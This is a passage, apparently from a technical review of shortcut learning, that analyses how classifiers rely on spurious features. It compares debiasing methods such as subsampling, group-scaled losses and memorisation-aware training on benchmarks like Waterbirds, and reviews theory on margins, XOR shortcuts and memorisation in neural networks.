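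The norm formula from the worked example shows both the benefit and the drawback. The next table uses 900 ordinary photographs, 100 exceptions, 20,000 noise features and a background with ten times the scale of the animal. It gives the maximum-margin classifier's accuracy on new ordinary photographs and on new exceptions.

| Training photographs | Faint animal (μ = 1) | Clearer animal (μ² = 20) |
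|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary, 100 exceptions | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0.1% |
| 200 ordinary, 100 exceptions | 97% and 6% | 100% and 32% |
| 100 ordinary, 100 exceptions | 54% and 54% | 98% and 98% |

When the groups are equal in size, the classifier gives the background no weight. If the animal is faint, however, 200 photographs are too few to learn it from, and the classifier is barely better than guessing. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 54%, but only because the classifier no longer relies on the background. When the animal is clearer, the same subsampling almost solves the problem. Partial balancing does not seem to be enough here, since in the middle row the classifier gets most new exceptions wrong even with only two ordinary photographs for each exception.

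Subsampling can also help when the model does not use noise to memorise examples. The maximum-margin classifier depends on the most extreme examples, and a larger group contains more extreme ones. The largest of 900 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.2, compared with 2.5 for 100 draws. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyses how this difference biases the classifier towards the shortcut. Subsampling removes the difference by making the groups equal in size.

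### Scaling the output by group

Another way to change the maximum-margin problem is to require larger margins on the exceptions, which keeps all the data. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, study a loss with three settings per group. For an example with margin m, it is

ω·log(1 + exp(ι − Δ·m)),

where ω is an ordinary weight, ι shifts the model's output (its logit) and Δ scales it. For large margins this is about exp(−(Δm − ι − log ω)). The shift and the weight are constants, so they become negligible as m grows, but Δ multiplies the margin and never does. Kini and colleagues prove that, on separable data, a linear model's direction converges to the solution of

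minimise ‖w‖² subject to Δ·m ≥ 1 for every example, with the Δ of its group.

If Δ is 1 for ordinary photographs and 1/3 for exceptions, each exception needs three times the margin of an ordinary photograph. This raises the exceptions' coefficients in the sum that makes up the weights. The background's weight falls to zero when the two groups' total coefficients are equal.

In the example with 900 ordinary photographs and 100 exceptions, this takes a margin ratio of about 8.3 for the faint animal and 3.9 for the clearer one. The classifier then gets 55% of new photographs right for the faint animal and 99.6% for the clearer one, slightly more than with subsampling. It does as well as a classifier trained on a balanced set of 4k(n − k)/n = 360 photographs, whereas subsampling leaves only 200. The right ratio depends on the strength of the animal feature. For the clearer animal, a ratio of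 9, the ratio of the group sizes, overcorrects: the background gets a negative weight, and accuracy on new ordinary photographs falls to about 71%.

A small Δ gives the exceptions less influence at the start of training than they would have under plain cross-entropy, because the gradient of the loss is proportional to Δ when all outputs are still zero. Kini and colleagues therefore add a shift ι that favours the exceptions at the start. They tested the combinations on Waterbirds, training for 300 passes and averaging over ten runs.

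| Loss | Worst-group accuracy | With group DRO added |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Shift only | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| Scale only | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| Shift and scale | 76.7% | 78.9% |

Most of the gain comes from scaling, as the theorem predicts. The differences between scaling alone and scaling with a shift are too small to interpret, because most of the standard deviations are about 2 points.

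Behnia and colleagues prove a similar contrast for data with an explicit shortcut. Their lower bound on worst-group error, described earlier for fixed weights, also holds for any shifts. But if each group's Δ is within a factor of two of its share of the data, and the weights and shifts are set to match, the worst-group error is at most Q(c(S_y + S_z)/√d), however rare the exceptions are. This upper bound holds when the stable signal is at least as strong as the shortcut and the dimension is above a constant times n² log n. In their simulation with 200 examples, the error with scaling fell to almost zero as the dimension grew.

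All these methods need to know which training examples are exceptions, and somebody has to label them.

### Memorisation-aware training

A model's predictions on examples it hasn't trained on can replace group labels, because a model that memorises exceptions gets new ones wrong. Bayat and colleagues build memorisation-aware training (MAT) on such predictions:

1. Split the training set randomly into halves and train a network on each, so that every example has one network that never saw it. This step comes from an earlier method, Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM), which also pushes the two networks towards shortcuts.
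2. Convert that network's output on the example into probabilities. A temperature setting, between 0.001 and 0.1 in the experiments, makes them close to 0 or 1.
3. Calibrate the probabilities. For each predicted label, work out how often each true label occurs, and use these frequencies in place of the raw prediction.
4. Train a new network with the logarithms of the calibrated probabilities added to its outputs. Stop when worst-group accuracy on validation data no longer improves.

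Suppose the held-out networks use only the background to classify the set of 90 ordinary photographs and 10 exceptions. The calibrated probability of the true label is 0.9 for an ordinary photograph and 0.1 for an exception. Adding the logarithms raises the margin of each ordinary photograph by log 9 and lowers that of each exception by the same amount. The new network therefore starts with the same gradients as the model that had learned only the background in the gradient starvation example. The two groups' gradients on the background weight cancel, so the network begins by learning the animal.

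But this shift is fixed, like ι in the loss of Kini and colleagues, so in a linear model on separable data it can't change the limit. In a small experiment by Bayat and colleagues, a shift does lead logistic regression to a different classifier, but they multiply that shift by the norm of the weights, so it grows with the margins. The shift in MAT doesn't grow, so early stopping is more important than their discussion suggests.

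The benchmark results are nevertheless good. "Validation groups" means that the researchers used true group labels only to choose settings and stopping times.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, true groups in training | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| Standard training, validation groups | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| MAT, validation groups | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
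| Standard training, no groups | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| XRM with group DRO, no groups | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| MAT, no groups | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |

MAT matches or slightly beats group DRO without group labels for training. Much of the gain may come from the held-out predictions rather than from the shift, since XRM uses the same kind of predictions to infer groups and does about as well as MAT. On CivilComments, XRM does better. With group labels for validation, two other methods also reached about 90.5% on Waterbirds.

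Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much the model memorised each Waterbirds training image. Their score is the drop in the predicted probability of an image's true label when that image is left out of training. Computing it exactly would require retraining once per image, so they approximated it. After standard training, the exceptions had higher scores than the ordinary images. After MAT, the scores were lower overall and similar across groups.

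### Selecting training data by memorisation

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use a signal of memorisation to choose a small training set, then train an ordinary network on it. Unlike a fixed shift, this selection changes the maximum-margin problem.

They assume that networks learn the shortcut before the stable feature. In their model of very wide networks, this happens when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the stable feature and α is the share of ordinary examples. Early in training, the expected margins are then positive on ordinary examples and negative on exceptions. A difficulty score based on the loss therefore mostly measures whether the background matches the label, rather than how hard the bird is to recognise.

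To separate the two, they train one network to rely on the shortcut by giving more weight, after each pass, to the examples it already fits best. They then train a second network with the logarithm of the first one's output added to its own, much as in MAT. Each example gets two scores, which are its average loss over the training of the first network and of the second. Average loss stands in for the leave-one-out measure of memorisation and takes less compute. The method first selects examples with a high first score, which should be the exceptions. It fills the remaining places from the other examples, spread across the range of the second score when the selected set is small.

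With 10% of the data and three runs per method, worst-group accuracy was as follows.

| Training set | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Random 10%, balanced with true group labels | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10% selected by the method | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

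MetaShift and UrbanCars are also image datasets with misleading context. On two datasets, the method does about as well as balancing with true labels, and on the other two it does better. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

The 10% budget happens to suit Waterbirds. Exceptions make up 5% of that dataset, so selecting all of them and filling the remaining places with other examples gives equal groups. On Colored MNIST, only 0.5% of images are exceptions, so the selected subset is still imbalanced, but the method gained 27 points over training on the full dataset.

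Wrong labels cause problems for any method that looks for examples with a high loss. A cow on grass mislabelled "camel" looks like a real camel on grass, because in both cases the background predicts "cow" and the label is "camel". If 1% of the ordinary images in Waterbirds had wrong labels, there would be about 46 of them, almost as many as the 56 waterbirds on land. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) don't use the loss to set each example's weight. They compare the training data with a small reference set that has group labels. They report the best worst-group accuracy to date on standard benchmarks and with noisy labels, even when the errors are concentrated in the rare groups.

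### Baselines differ between papers

Gains are hard to compare across these papers because their results for standard training differ so much. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), for example, flags likely exceptions by how a fully trained model responds to perturbed inputs, then rebalances the data. It reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, based on a single run.

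| Standard training in | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* | 57.3% | – |
| Sagawa and colleagues, until convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Kini and colleagues | 68.1% | – |
| Puli and colleagues, tuned with group labels | 70.8% | 72.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues, tuned with group labels | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Fazla and Hashemi, classes weighted equally | 81.2% | – |

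Stopping time, tuning and class weights probably explain much of this spread. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* reports 80.8% after rebalancing, slightly below Fazla and Hashemi's baseline.

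## What carries over to neural networks

The benchmark results come from deep networks, but most of the theorems concern linear models. The linear account requires that training favour large margins at small weight norms and that the model fit the exceptions by memorising them. Either condition could fail in a network.

### Margins in nonlinear networks

A network is **homogeneous** if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L, for some fixed L. An L-layer network has this property if it has no bias terms and uses the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved the main result for homogeneous networks. Their theorem applies once the total cross-entropy on the training set has fallen below log 2. The network then classifies every training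 example correctly, because a single misclassified example would have a loss of at least log 2.

Let θ be the list of all parameters and f(θ; x) the output. The normalised margin is the smallest margin divided by ‖θ‖^L. Lyu and Li showed that a smoothed version of it never decreases after that point, and that the direction of θ approaches points satisfying the KKT conditions for this problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

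This is the linear maximum-margin problem with the network's output in place of w·x. The normalised margin again grows slowly. In a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, it was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. When Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached 0.0012 in the same number of passes.

Later work covers more architectures and optimisers. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to nearly homogeneous networks, including some with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The loss must first fall below a stricter threshold, and the margin problem concerns the network's limiting form as its parameters become extremely large. Networks in use may be far from this limit. In a two-layer network with one residual connection,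 for example, the residual connection drops out of the limiting form.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, show that the optimiser still determines which norm the margin is measured against. Adam with ε set to zero favours a large margin relative to the largest absolute parameter value. Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, favours a large margin relative to the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix. Their theorems assume that the direction of the parameters converges and the learning rate decays.

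### Why the maximum margin is harder to interpret

In a linear model, weights that satisfy the KKT conditions must be the maximum-margin classifier. The margin-maximisation problem for a network isn't convex, so the same conditions guarantee much less. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can converge to a point that is not even a local optimum of this problem. On some datasets, this happens with positive probability from a random start.

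A network can miss the solution with the smallest norm. Take two training examples of the same class at (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼). A single hidden neuron that fits both has to point straight up, which requires a squared parameter norm of 8. Two neurons, one for each example, need only 3.9. But if the first neuron starts out pointing up and the second starts with a negative input on both examples, the second outputs zero, gets no gradient and never changes. Training then ends at the solution with the larger norm. So even if a shortcut solution has a smaller norm, that doesn't guarantee that a network will find it.

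Minimising the norm of the parameters can also favour different input features than in the linear theory. Vardi and colleagues cite results for networks without activation functions, which still compute a linear function w·x. In a fully connected network of this kind, minimising the parameter norm minimises the Euclidean norm of w, as in the linear theory. In a two-layer diagonal network, where each input has its own hidden neuron, it minimises the sum of the absolute values of w's entries.

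This makes memorising require a larger norm than using the animal. In the earlier example with 20,000 noise features and 100 exceptions, ignoring the animal took a squared Euclidean norm of only about 0.03, against 1 for using the animal alone. If the norm is instead the sum of absolute weights, using the animal alone still takes 1, but memorising the 100 exceptions takes at least about 4.8, because thousands of tiny weights add up. The pull toward large margins carries over to many networks, but whether it leads to the shortcut depends on the architecture.

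### A shortcut that is simpler than the stable feature

In the linear models, the animal and the background are equally simple. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a network for which the stable feature is harder to compute. Each input has d coordinates (d here counts all of them), and each coordinate is +1 or −1:

- The first two coordinates determine the label, y = −x₁x₂. It is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or, or XOR.
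- The third coordinate is the shortcut. It equals the label except in the leftover group, which makes up a share π of the data. In a fixed training set, π would be k/n.
- The other coordinates are random noise.

The stable feature is perfectly predictive, but neither x₁ nor x₂ alone carries any information about the label. A linear classifier using only these two coordinates can't classify all four combinations correctly, whereas using the shortcut takes just one weight.

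LaBonte and Muthukumar study a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a·max(0, w·x), and the network outputs the average of these values. They train both layers together on the logistic loss, starting from small random weights and drawing a fresh batch of examples at every step.

At the start, every example has nearly the same influence on the gradient, so a neuron's shortcut weight grows at a rate of about |a|(½ − π) in the helpful direction. The XOR part of the weights gets a useful gradient only from examples on which it determines whether the neuron is active. With small random weights, the noise coordinates usually determine this instead. For d = 100 and π = 10%, formulas in the proof imply that the shortcut weight initially grows about ten times as fast as the XOR part. This ratio grows in proportion to √d.

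Training then goes through three phases, where η is the learning rate:

1. **Phase Ia** takes about √(log d/d)/η steps. The shortcut weight of each neuron comes to have the same sign as its output weight a, so every neuron now pushes the output in the direction the shortcut indicates.
2. **Phase Ib** takes about log log d/η steps. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially, but they start from a much smaller push. By the end of this phase, the network's answer on a typical input is simply x₃.
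3. **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The margin is about γ on examples in the shortcut group and about −γ on the leftover group, and γ keeps growing, though more slowly. The XOR weights hardly grow at all.

Two effects hold back the XOR weights in Phase II. The shortcut group already has large margins, so it contributes little gradient, as in gradient starvation. The shortcut weight has also become so large that it almost always determines whether a neuron is active, so changing the XOR weights rarely makes a difference that the network could learn from.

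The theorem describes the network after about log(d)/η steps, or slightly fewer if the initial weights are not too small. With probability approaching 1 as d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on the shortcut group and to 0 on the leftover group.

LaBonte and Muthukumar compare this with an earlier result that a network of the same kind learns XOR in about log(d)/η steps when there is no shortcut. The comparison is slightly loose because their proof covers a period shorter by a factor of log log d when the initial weights are moderately small. The proof covers the full period when the weights start much smaller, but they suggest that such small initial weights slow the learning of XOR even further.

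### Why the leftover share has to vanish

The theorem requires π to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the leftover group has to become an ever smaller share of the data as the dimension grows. The condition comes from the balance of gradients on the shortcut weight in Phase II. The shortcut group pushes the weight up with a total strength of (1 − π)/(1 + exp(γ)), and the leftover group pushes it down with π/(1 + exp(−γ)). The difference is

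1/(1 + exp(γ)) − π.

The proof covers training until γ reaches about log log d, when the first term is about 1/log d. A larger π would make the difference negative before then, and the shortcut weight would start to shrink. With a million coordinates, 1/log d is about 7%, so the required share need not be tiny in practice, though the theorem's constants are unspecified.

If π stays fixed, the two forces cancel at γ = log((1 − π)/π). For 10% exceptions this is log 9, the same point at which the background stopped growing in the gradient starvation example. The leftover group still has a high loss there, so it keeps supplying gradient for XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse this stage in a simplified model with one neuron. The XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

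2π(1 − π)·log((1 − π)/π)

and eventually overtakes the shortcut weight. Starting from an XOR weight of 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.05, the formula gives these times:

| Leftover share, π | Shortcut margin at the balance point, γ | Steps until XOR overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | about 370 |
| 1% | 4.6 | about 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | about 11,400 |

In this simplified model, rare exceptions delay the stable feature but don't prevent the network from learning it. Simulations of the full network with d = 100 showed the same result. When the leftover share was large enough, several neurons learned XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Some neurons then computed XOR, while others still carried the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved this for the full network.

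### How this differs from the linear account

Every batch is fresh, so the network never sees an example twice and can't gain anything by memorising one. It relies on the shortcut here because it learns the shortcut first. In the linear account with noise features, the model relies on the shortcut because memorising the exceptions takes smaller weights than using the stable feature, and longer training doesn't remove that reliance.

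The difference in weight norm is too small to explain the XOR result. To give every example in the shortcut group a margin of 1, a two-layer ReLU network that uses only XOR needs a squared parameter norm about 1.4 times that of one that uses only the shortcut. In the linear example with B = 10, the ratio is 100. The difference in early learning speed between XOR and the shortcut is much larger than the difference in norm and increases with the dimension.

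The theorem is therefore closer to statistical skew, in which slow training leaves the model relying on a shortcut that it would eventually stop using. It also supports simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple features before complex ones, as another cause of reliance on shortcuts.

Ordinary training reuses a fixed set of examples, so both mechanisms could operate together. Before the network learns XOR, it could memorise the leftover examples and so remove the gradient it needs to learn XOR. It would then never learn XOR, rather than just learning it late. This is a natural conjecture from the two theories, but the XOR theorem doesn't cover it.

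### How easily networks learn shortcut labels

Experiments support the claim that image networks learn shortcuts first. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds and tracked its outputs on landbirds over land, the largest group. They also gave the network the bird and the background separately, and its output settled much sooner on backgrounds than on birds.

Lim and colleagues measure how easy a labelling is to learn, which they call its **availability**. Let K be the matrix whose entry for two images is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output on them. If two images have similar gradients, a training step on one also changes the output on the other. For a list g of labels, one for each image, availability is

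gᵀKg / (‖g‖²·‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the root of the sum of the squared entries. It is high when images with the same label have similar gradients, so that learning one helps with the others. They contrast it with **predictability**, the average of g times the true label. A shortcut that matches 95% of labels has a predictability of 0.9.

They computed availability on 500 random training images while training a pretrained ResNet-18. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels were more available than the true labels. In a simpler experiment, they used a patch in the corner of images of handwritten digits as the shortcut. Its availability rose as they enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, much as a larger scale B makes the background easier to use in the linear model.

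The measure tends to understate the gap, because the two labellings agree on most images. In the worked example with 20,000 noise features, the background labels are only about 1.4 times as available as the true labels, although the background has 100 times the variance of the animal.

A more serious problem is that Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by looking for a labelling that matched the network's predictions on test images. The network's higher test accuracy on those labels therefore follows from how they were chosen. The availability result is more informative, but it also concerns labels chosen to agree with the trained network.

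### Direct measurements of memorisation

Learning the shortcut quickly doesn't show how a network fits the exceptions. One way to find out is to measure **self-influence**, the leave-one-out score from the previous section. It is how much the predicted probability of an example's true label drops when the network trains without that example.

The linear theory predicts much higher self-influence for exceptions than for ordinary photographs. In the worked example with 1,000 photographs and 20,000 noise features, leaving out an ordinary photograph lowers its margin from 1 to about 0.67, while leaving out an exception lowers its margin from 1 to about −0.63. If training has scaled all the margins up fivefold, the self-influence is about 0.03 for the ordinary photograph and 0.95 for the exception.

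Bayat and colleagues estimated self-influence with a method called TRAK, and the higher scores of the Waterbirds exceptions fit this prediction. But self-influence doesn't show which features the network used. There are only 56 waterbirds on land, so the network may also learn something from each image about recognising birds in that setting, which would raise the image's score.

Two other studies look for memorisation in individual neurons. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, then zeroed up to three neurons (here, convolutional channels) with the largest gradients for each group. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 points in the shortcut groups, but by up to 11.96 points in the leftover groups (22 of the 184 landbirds on water). Changing these neurons lowered training accuracy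 on the leftover groups but left test accuracy fairly stable, as one would expect if the neurons stored details of particular training images.

However, the network had not fitted all the exceptions in the first place:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

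Training accuracy is about 12 points higher than test accuracy in each leftover group, so the network may have memorised some of the training images. But it also gets many exceptions wrong in training, and that error rate accounts for most of its error rate on new exceptions. A group with accuracy near 50% probably has many images close to the decision boundary, so almost any damage to the network would change more predictions there than in other groups.

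In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) provide stronger evidence from CelebA. They used 100 images of blond men and 100 images of people from other groups. For each image, they removed neurons from a ResNet-50 one at a time until its prediction changed. At each step, they picked a neuron whose removal would affect the prediction for that image but not those for a random batch of other images. Predictions for blond men changed after fewer removals. In about 75% of cases, removing the neurons tied to an image of a blond man improved worst-group accuracy on test images.

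They then built a network that confines memorisation to known neurons. In one layer, every training example uses a shared 20% of the neurons, plus its own fixed random selection from the other 80%. The network switches off that 80% at test time. Worst-group test accuracy was around 80% with this setup, but levelled off around 45% when those neurons were left on, about the same as after ordinary training.

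This is the most direct test of the three, because it changes the suspected cause within a single trained network. It still leaves an alternative explanation. Blond people are the smaller class in CelebA, and dropping neurons may make the network predict "blond" more often, which would improve accuracy on blond men whether or not those neurons had memorised training examples.

### Larger and pretrained models

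Pretraining does not remove shortcuts. Lim and colleagues found their more available shortcut labels in a network that was already pretrained. Fazla and Hashemi used CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images and captions, to look for similar pairs of Waterbirds images. They show pairs whose CLIP features are similar because of the backgrounds, even though the birds look very different. These are selected examples, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

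Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested pretrained models on images derived from ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, varying the background and the object's size and position. Most of the models relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre. This fits the linear theory, in which a model relies more on the shortcut than on a perfect stable feature only if the stable feature is weak enough. Methods designed to reduce shortcut use did little to improve worst-group accuracy when size and position changed.

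Large datasets can contain shortcuts that people don't notice. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) cites earlier findings that networks trained on ImageNet-scale data use patterns in an image's frequency spectrum, such as those produced by a zebra's regular stripes. More data of the same kind would not remove such a shortcut, because the new images would contain it too.

These findings concern pretraining more than size. Pretrained models often differ in architecture and training data as well as in size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect that Sagawa and colleagues measured in 2020 by widening one network. The XOR theorem is more informative about size because it holds for any number of hidden neurons from about log⁵ d up to a large power of d, so narrow and wide networks alike rely on the shortcut. This conflicts with a general rule that larger models rely more on shortcuts. It is compatible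 with the narrower explanation of the 2020 experiments, that size did harm by letting the network memorise exceptions, because a network trained on fresh batches can't memorise them.

Results on small networks also conflict on the effect of the learning rate. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) added artificial shortcuts to four small image datasets and compared fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Higher learning rates strengthened shortcut learning, whereas Barsbey and colleagues found that they weakened it. A difference in the exceptions, the training images where the shortcut doesn't match the label, may explain the conflict. Barsbey and colleagues' proposed mechanism depends on the high loss of misclassified exceptions, so it can't operate if the training set has none.
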